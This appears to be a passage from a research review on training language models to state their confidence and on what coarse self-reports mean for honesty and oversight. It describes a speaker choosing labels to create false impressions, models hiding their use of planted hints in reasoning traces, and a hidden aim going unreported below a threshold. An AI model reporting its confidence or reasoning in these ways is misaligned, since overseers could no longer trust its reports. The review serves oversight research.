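Changing the prompt is easy and sometimes makes reports finer. Dai and Wang got more varied reports with a 0–20 scale, and Zhang and colleagues got them by including worked examples with different ratings. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, adding an explanatory document raised the information about the injected concept available from Qwen's late layers from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The document did not change the model's weights, so the model could already carry that information. Training can change reports much more, but the effect depends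 on the training target.

### Training on counts of right answers

Before training, Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence predicted whether its answers were correct much less well than probes on its activations did. Cacioli found that 97.7% of the model's ratings on 1,000 trivia questions were at the top of the scale. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.554, while the probes scored 0.62 to 0.84. Cacioli cites a similar range, 0.6 to 0.8, from earlier work on small models.

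Cacioli preregistered the study, fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results. Gemma answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten, and fine-tuned the model to state it. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it measures how often the answers are correct rather than how often they agree. If the model gave the same wrong answer ten times, its target would be 5% even though its answers were consistent.

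The planned version failed. Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. About 87% of these had a target confidence of 95%, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. The AUROC of its reports fell to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%.

Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, AUROC stayed at 0.501, about chance, so practice at writing confidence ratings cannot explain the gain. The result still needs replication, because Cacioli designed this experiment after seeing the earlier attempt fail.

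The rescued model ranked answers better but used essentially two labels. It reported 5% for 494 answers, of which 22.3% were right, and 95% for 498, of which 77.1% were right. The labels provide about 0.23 of the 1 bit needed to know whether an answer is right. The model probably used only two because Gemma had got 85% of the training questions either right every time or wrong every time.

Cacioli compares the 0.774 with an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-answer counts and calls the difference a compression loss. That standard is too high, because nobody can compute those counts without the answer key. The best probe's 0.84 is a fairer target.

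The gain was smaller on MMLU, which was not part of the training. AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, while accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%. The training changed the answers as well as the reports, so the two AUROC scores were computed on different sets of answers.

### Teaching a model when to hedge

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) trained a model to hedge its answers based on how well its repeated answers agreed, which requires no answer key. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 factual questions and measured internal confidence in an answer as the share of the other nine that did not contradict it. They then added one of nine hedges to each answer according to that confidence, from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40% to 55%) to "certain" (above 90%), and fine-tuned the model on the results.

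To score a model, they took the gap between its internal confidence in each answer and the confidence that its wording conveyed, and subtracted the gap from 1. They averaged the scores so that each tenth of the confidence range counted equally. A perfect model scores 1, and one whose wording is unrelated to its confidence scores about 0.5. The table shows the results for OLMo2 13B:

| | PopQA (used in training) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
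|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Prompt that asks for hedges | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Trained to weave hedges into answers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Trained to predict a number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Almost all of the gain transferred to the two other sets, although these also consist of short factual questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points.

The trained model used all nine hedges on PopQA, and their published shares imply an entropy of about 2.6 bits, out of a possible 3.2. It labelled a third of its answers "impossible", which follows from the training rule when the model seldom gives the same answer twice.

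Having only nine labels explains little of the remaining error. Perfect use of the nine hedges would still leave an average gap of about 0.03, while the trained model's gap was 0.22. This fits the last row of the table, where a version that outputs a continuous number through an added layer scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher.

Of the methods that train stated confidence, the one from Eikema and colleagues has the best evidence that reports came to follow an internal measure. They do not test whether the model hedges less on right answers than on wrong ones, and they note that a model can be consistently wrong.

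### A reward for honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out many replies, and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = z − (q − z)²

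The penalty (q − z)² is the Brier score of a single answer. Suppose the answer has a chance p of being right. The average of z is then p, and so is the average of z², so the expected penalty is

q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected reward depends on the reported confidence q only through the term −(q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right. It is highest when q equals p, and rounding p to q lowers it by (p − q)². With an honest report, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p², so it is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right. When Damani and colleagues used the penalty without the reward for correctness, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

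This reward barely discourages fine rounding. Reporting 0.95 when p is 0.93 lowers the expected reward by 0.0004, while a right answer adds a full point. This loss is also hard to learn from experience, because reporting 0.95 scores 0.0024 higher than reporting 0.93 in the 93% of cases where the answer is right, and 0.0376 lower in the other 7%. It would take about 2,600 answers at p = 0.93 to separate the two reports' average scores by two standard errors.

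The same formula gives the value of each additional label. If p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the model reports the middle of one of k equal cells, the average cost is 1/(12k²):

| Labels | Average cost of rounding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | 0.0008 |
| 20 | 0.0002 |

A model that already reports confidence in tenths has almost nothing to gain from a finer scale. The incentive to report accurately still applies on a coarse scale. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) proves that rewards of this kind favour the available value just above or just below the true probability.

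Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Compared with training on correctness alone, the Brier reward lowered expected calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, with nearly the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, AUROC was almost as high, at 0.68, but calibration error was 0.21, so the confidence ranking transferred better than the calibration. Prompting the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only to 0.34.

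The reports also spread over the whole scale instead of piling up above 0.9. However, *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026) examined the individual values after the same kind of training on mathematics and found only values with one decimal place, such as 0.8 and 0.9. This fits the tiny penalty for rounding to tenths.

### Why the labels stay few

Reinforcement learning can also fail to spread reports because the model rarely tries other values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that fewer than 5% of three models' confidence reports were below 0.5 before this training. If a model gives value i a probability of π(i), the push on that value's logit is

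π(i) × (expected reward for i − average expected reward)

A value with a probability of 0.001 gets only a thousandth of the update that its advantage would otherwise produce. In Qwen3-8B, training with the Brier reward lowered calibration error but did not raise AUROC.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. They had the model answer each question 50 times and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. They then used equal numbers of examples for every target value. They tested this with four reporting formats:

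| Format | AUROC on mathematics, Brier reward only | AUROC on mathematics, with the added stage | AUROC on other tasks, with the added stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, medium, high | 0.736 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 9 | 0.790 | 0.841 | 0.694 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 | 0.818 | 0.861 | 0.712 |
| 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 | 0.818 | 0.863 | 0.713 |

With the added stage, going from 3 labels to 10 raised AUROC on mathematics by 0.046, and going from 10 to 21 raised it by another 0.019. Going from 21 to 101 added only about 0.003, but calibration error still fell from 12.1 to 8.6 points. About 20 labels therefore seem to be enough for ranking these answers, though a finer scale can help calibration.

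On tasks outside mathematics, the fine-tuning stage on its own improved calibration but worsened ranking. Calibration error fell from 46.9 to 25.5 points, while AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612.

Rodriguez and Rohrbach directly reward variety in confidence scores. One reward is larger when fewer other answers in the batch have nearly the same confidence, and another favours underused parts of the scale. They combine these with a coverage reward, which is based on the confidence threshold that would let a user accept the most answers at a given error rate. This reward favours right answers above the threshold and wrong ones below it. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B trained and tested on mathematics. The last column gives the error rate among accepted answers, averaged as the user accepts more of them.

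| Rewards for confidence | Answers a user can accept with at most 5% errors | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.8% | 19.3% |
| Brier and variety | 16.3% | 19.3% |
| Brier, variety and coverage | 42.4% | 12.5% |

Adding the variety rewards alone did not change the average error rate. They helped under the strict 5% limit, but even splitting a large label at random can help meet such a limit, as with Merdjanovska and colleagues' film reviews. The improvement in ranking came from the coverage reward.

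Much of that improvement did not transfer to other subjects. On those, the model trained on mathematics with all three rewards had an average error rate of 37.7%, compared with 38.7% for the Brier reward alone and 41.5% for the Brier and variety rewards together. Transfer was somewhat better after training on HotpotQA, with the full method lowering the error rate on other tasks from 36.6% to 33.2%.

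### Training on injected activations

Introspection fine-tuning trains a model to report a state that researchers have set themselves. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept vector into one of ten sentences and trained Llama models to name that sentence, choosing the layer and strength at random for each example. They tested the models on new concepts and averaged accuracy over all layers and strengths:

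| Model size | Finding the sentence, before | After | Comparing two strengths, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 9.6% | 60.6% | 30.2% | 47.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 14.4% | 34.7% | 41.6% | 42.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 16.8% | 28.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |

Chance accuracy is 10% for identifying which of ten sentences received the injection and 50% for comparing injection strengths. The identification test moves the injection while keeping the ten sentences the same, so a model cannot work out the right answer from the text. The gains on this test are therefore good evidence that training made the reports depend more on activations.

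The models got better at localisation but did not learn to judge degrees of strength. Hahami and colleagues describe the ability as transferring to strength comparison, because the smallest model reached 52.2% when they also trained it to name the concept. That is barely above chance, and the rise from 30.2% may mostly mean that the model stopped favouring the weaker injection.

### Combining hidden features with written reasoning

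Researchers can also avoid the verbal report and read confidence from hidden activations while using the model's written reasoning to improve the reading. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Fall Short*, trained a second copy of the language model as an estimator. It reads a question and a reply and predicts, from its own last activation, whether the answer is right. They then trained the answering model with the Brier-style reward, but replaced its stated confidence with the estimator's score s:

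reward = z − (s − z)²

The answering model therefore earns more by writing reasoning that lets the estimator tell whether the answer is right. After each round, Xu and colleagues retrained the estimator on the new replies. The table compares the AUROC of three methods in Qwen3-8B:

| Training and test | Stated confidence after Brier-reward training | Estimator without joint training | Combined method |
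|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same task | 0.596 | 0.757 | 0.800 |
| HotpotQA, six other sets | 0.646 | 0.724 | 0.738 |
| Mathematics, same kind of task | 0.625 | 0.862 | 0.878 |
| Mathematics, five other sets | 0.600 | 0.684 | 0.698 |

Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence did slightly better than a separate classifier on HotpotQA (0.69 against 0.66). Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons trained the classifier for too long. When they trained their own estimator for longer, its Brier score on other tasks worsened from 0.184 to 0.258.

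The combined method ranks answers better, but it doesn't produce a finer self-report because the answering model never states a confidence. The gap between the estimator and stated confidence also doesn't directly measure what reporting loses, because the estimator is an entire retrained network and may compute independently whether an answer is right.

### Access or plausible variation?

Training could teach a model to vary its reports plausibly without giving it better access to its internal state. This substitution would occur if, for instance, a model learned to report low confidence on questions about obscure people and high confidence on those about famous people. Cacioli raises this possibility for the rescued Gemma model. It also applies to the hedges, since some topics reliably produce scattered answers and a model could learn to hedge on those topics.

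Variation in self-reports alone is weak evidence that a model has access to its internal states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares verbal reports with probe scores in two model families. Within each tenth of the scale, the verbal reports varied more than the probe scores but separated right from wrong answers less well.

Transfer to new tasks is better evidence but not conclusive, because cues such as obscurity work on many tasks. Cacioli's control with shuffled targets rules out learning the format as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out learning such cues. Plunkett and colleagues' training on decision weights has a similar problem, since accurate reports about new agents could come from better use of the scale.

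Researchers could test whether a model has access to its own state by changing the state while keeping the text the same, as Hahami and colleagues do. For confidence, they could run Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, which swaps activations between questions, both before and after training. If training improved access, the reports should follow the swapped activation more closely after training. They could also train a different model on the first model's confidence targets, as Binder and colleagues did for predictions of behaviour. If the second model predicted the first one's internal confidence just as well, the first would have shown no special access to its own state.

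## What does coarse reporting mean for honesty and oversight?

Even after training, models state their confidence on a coarse scale. Whether a coarse report is honest depends on what the listener takes it to mean and on why the detail is missing.

### Three speakers

One account of honesty requires only that speakers say what they believe, while another also requires them to avoid creating false impressions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes both requirements. *Model Integrity and Character* quotes the relevant parts: Claude sincerely asserts only things it believes to be true, and it "never tries to create false impressions of itself or the world".

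Imagine three people, a rounder, a constant speaker and a misleading speaker, who each state how sure they are of an answer.

The rounder gives the nearest multiple of ten, and listeners know this. When the rounder is 87% sure and says 90, the statement means "between 85 and 95", which the rounder believes. Nobody gets a false impression, so the report is honest on both accounts. The nine hedges that Eikema and colleagues taught their models work the same way. The researchers based the hedges' ranges on a meta-analysis of how people interpret such phrases, so a reader should take "very likely" to mean roughly the assigned 80% to 90%.

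The constant speaker says 95 every time, which matches their belief only when they are about 95% sure. Someone who hears a single report will probably take it as information about that answer, while someone who has heard a hundred of them will ignore it. The constant speaker isn't trying to mislead anyone, so they could pass a test for intent to deceive even when they don't say what they believe.

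The misleading speaker chooses labels for their effect. Saying 95% when 60% sure is dishonest on both accounts, but coarse labels make it possible to mislead without saying anything false. A speaker could give the exact figure whenever it is high, and say "more likely than not" when it is 51%. A listener who takes that to mean 75%, the middle of the range, is 24 points too high. Every statement matches the speaker's belief, so this is dishonest only on the account that rules out creating false impressions. Wider labels leave more room to mislead in this way.

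Coarse reports alone are not evidence that a model intends to mislead. To show that it does, researchers would have to keep its internal state fixed and find that its label changes with what the model stands to gain. The remarks that Zhang and colleagues added to prompts are poor evidence of such an effect, because praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised confidence ratings.

### Do models have a convention of their own?

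A model could use "perhaps" differently from people and still report its confidence reliably, if it always used the word at the same level of confidence, because listeners could learn its convention. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, measured by agreement among repeated answers. They treated the absence of a hedge as another label.

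On new questions from the same dataset, the average confidence for a hedge differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, it differed by 0.12 to 0.29. A listener would therefore need to learn what each hedge means separately for each kind of task. Different hedges also had similar averages, although confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1.

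The order of the labels was more stable, with a rank correlation between datasets of at least 0.68 in 11 of the 13 models. However, much of this stability came from the label for no hedge. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it did not fall in Qwen3-1.7B. In many models, the most dependable signal is whether a sentence has a hedge at all, so their hedging is close to a code with two labels.

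### Scoring the match between words and confidence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, gave an early definition of honest uncertainty that does not depend on whether the answer is right. They compare the decisiveness of each claim in a response with the model's confidence in it. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim being true, based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 resampled answers that do not contradict the claim. The score is 1 minus the average gap between the two, with all confidence levels weighted equally. Eikema and colleagues later used this score for their hedges.

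Five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions with an ordinary prompt, because they never hedged. When a prompt asked for hedges, the best score was 0.70.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. That is right for a model that always sounds certain, but not for every such model. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, imaginary speakers would score as follows:

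| Speaker | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Always sounds certain | 0.50 |
| Always says 95% | 0.55 |
| States a random number from 0% to 100% | 0.67 |
| Always says 50% | 0.75 |
| Says 25% when below one half and 75% when above | 0.88 |
| Uses nine equal steps correctly | 0.97 |

A speaker who always said 50% would therefore score higher than every model in the 2024 study while conveying nothing, so the score needs a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence. The table also shows that coarse labels cannot be the main reason for the low scores, since a speaker who used only two labels correctly would score 0.88.

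*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets. It replaced the 2024 method of scoring decisiveness, which correlated with human ratings at only 0.21, with one that reached 0.67. The main result still held, with average faithfulness scores of 0.36 to 0.54 for ordinary prompts and 0.50 to 0.62 for the best of the simple requests for hedging. More elaborate prompts about self-reflection improved faithfulness by up to 61%.

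Liu and colleagues also found that methods for making confidence match accuracy can make it less faithful. One method, which has the model list facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence, lowered faithfulness scores on four datasets from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Faithfulness is a separate goal from accuracy, because a model that is internally certain of a false answer is being faithful when it sounds certain. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call this an honest mistake in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

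Training a model to reason in writing can also make it sound doubtful without making it less sure, which would mislead readers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned on reasoning traces. On graduate-level questions, decisiveness fell from 0.96 to 0.58, but a confidence measure that combines hidden states with token probabilities rose from 0.91 to 0.93.

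### A report that its state causes

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective only if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They require the causal link because a report can match an internal state by luck.

In one of two cases that Comșa and Shanahan discuss, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a poem about elephants, then described its creative process and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. The model could not have done so, and they conclude that it was most likely imitating how people describe their writing.

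The other case concerns sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly estimated that its temperature was low, based on how consistent its recent replies had been. At a high temperature, it did not answer the same question correctly. Comșa and Shanahan accept the correct estimate as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the estimate.

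Zakharova, in *Missing the Subject*, objects that the model could have used the same evidence to judge another system's temperature, so its estimate is an inference from public text rather than self-knowledge. The case also fails the internality criterion in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which excludes reports that depend on the model's earlier output. If a model can only infer its state from what it has written, an overseer with the same text could make the same inference. This matters for oversight when the text is misleading or incomplete.

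The rounder meets the causal requirement because their report changes when the state crosses a boundary, while the constant speaker's report never changes. The misleading speaker's report may also depend on the state, since they have to know what they are hiding. Causation therefore does not guarantee honesty, which is why the report must also be accurate. A consistent liar can be more useful to an overseer than a constant speaker, because anyone who discovers that the liar always swaps "safe" and "unsafe" can recover the truth.

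### Errors that share the top label

Consider an overseer who uses stated confidence to decide which answers to check. In Dai and Wang's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68.4% of its answers, and 79% of those answers were right. Out of 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported at 100 | 540 | 144 | 684 |

The strictest possible rule, accepting only answers with a report of 100, still lets through all 144 errors. No threshold on the report can separate them from the 540 right answers, because all 684 answers have the same reported value. An overseer who can tolerate 5% errors cannot meet that limit by raising the threshold, and has to check the answers or find another source of information.

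The exact number of errors is uncertain. Dai and Wang also report an overall accuracy of 78% and an AUROC of 0.79 for this model, and the published averages are inconsistent if they describe one pool of answers. With 79% accuracy at the top label and 78% overall, the AUROC could not exceed 0.57. If the AUROC and the overall accuracy are correct instead, at most about 76 errors can have the top label. The problem would be about half as large, but a threshold still could not separate those errors from the correct answers with the same label.

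### Slow change and missing admissions

Coarse reports can also hide a gradual change until it is large. Suppose each new version of a model is less likely to answer a certain question correctly, with the chance falling from 80% to 10% in steps of 10 points. If the model reports like the imaginary Reporter A, it prints 95 until the chance reaches 20%, when it switches to 80. An overseer who watches only the printed number sees no change over the first six versions, even though the chance has fallen from 80% to 30%.

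Asking many varied questions helps, because some of them will be near a boundary and the share of 95s will fall gradually. Varied questions work badly if nearly all the internal states are far from the boundary. For example, suppose a model is asked whether it has some hidden aim, and the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" rises from −8 to −4. The probability of "Yes" rises from 0.03% to 1.8%. Greedy decoding prints "No" both times, and even 100 sampled answers would contain only about two "Yes" answers on average, though the change would be clear from the logits.

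When a model answers "no" to a question about whether it is in some state, the state may be present but below the threshold for reporting. How much an overseer should learn from the "no" depends on how often the model reports the state when it is present (h) and when it is absent (f). If the overseer first gives the state a probability p, then after a "no" that probability should become p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

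probability = p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported injected concepts about 20% of the time at best, and it almost never reported one when nothing had been injected. Such a report would therefore be strong evidence of an injection. But if the probability of an injection is 50% beforehand, the absence of a report lowers it only to 44%. If the model correctly reported 90% of injections, the absence of a report would lower the probability to 9%.

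Models also leave out admissions in ordinary use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes experiments in which models used hints planted in their prompts but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. An overseer who searched the traces for admissions would have missed most cases.

When a model does not report an internal state, an overseer cannot tell from that alone whether the model had information about the state and did not express it, or had none. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* concludes that the models it studied process information about an internal change and regulate its expression before they answer. In other cases, there may be nothing to express. Yona, Geva and Matias cite work in which models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but this ability did not extend to factual errors. They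 infer that a model cannot report an error that it does not represent internally.

### How serious is the problem?

Coarse reports still rank answers well enough to decide which ones to check first or to weight votes. They are less useful for meeting a strict limit on errors. In a simulation by Yona, Geva and Matias, reducing errors from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers when the score had an AUROC of 0.71, and about 28% when it had an AUROC of 0.85. Finer labels would not remove this loss unless they also separated right from wrong answers better.

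Round numbers are defensible, because people round too and rounding to the nearest multiple of five changes a figure by at most 2.5 points. But these reasons don't justify a model's reports staying in a narrow range near the top of the scale, or its hedges changing meaning between tasks.

The strongest reply is that internal measures also have faults. Gani and colleagues applied three of them to the same reasoning traces. Decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with agreement among resampled steps. Depending on the measure, an overseer could conclude that a model's wording follows its confidence moderately well or hardly at all. Probes for truth often fail on new kinds of question, and tools that translate activations into text can invent details. Both methods also need access to activations, which outside auditors often lack.

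These faults are a reason to compare measures rather than rely on the report alone. When stated confidence is high and an internal measure is low, either could be wrong, so the answer deserves a closer look. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging such answers, abstaining, or sampling more. An auditor without access to a model's internals can still ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

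### What developers and overseers can do

The easiest improvement is to publish how often each reported value occurs and how many of the answers with that value are right. Dai and Wang advise inspecting the distribution of reports before interpreting any calibration score. A single average would not show that 684 of 1,000 answers share a label. Zhang and colleagues advise against using reports for fine distinctions when the reports cluster near the top of the scale. They recommend using more varied reports for ranking only after testing them on separate data from the same task.

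Where output probabilities are available, overseers should record them for both the answer and the report. Probabilities for the digits of the rating may add little, as Merdjanovska and colleagues found, so agreement among repeated answers is also worth recording. Even a modest second measure could help find errors among the 684 answers. Suppose its AUROC among them is 0.70 and its scores for right and wrong answers each follow a normal curve. Checking the 137 answers with the lowest scores would find about 55 of the 144 errors, compared with 29 for 137 answers chosen at random.

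Researchers should measure a model's internal state before they ask the model about it. A reading taken after the question can make a report look like a better guide to the model's earlier state than it is, as Martorell and Bianchi's mood ratings showed. If the question might also affect later behaviour, researchers can copy the conversation and ask in only one copy.

Finally, developers should test reports by changing the model's internal state while keeping the text the same. This can expose a model that hedges because of cues in the text, such as rare names, rather than its own uncertainty. If developers intervene at several known strengths and include control questions and trials with no change, they can also measure the rates h and f for the states tested. An overseer needs these rates to decide how much evidence a "no" provides. The rates may not hold for states that arise naturally,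 so developers should publish the test conditions with the results.
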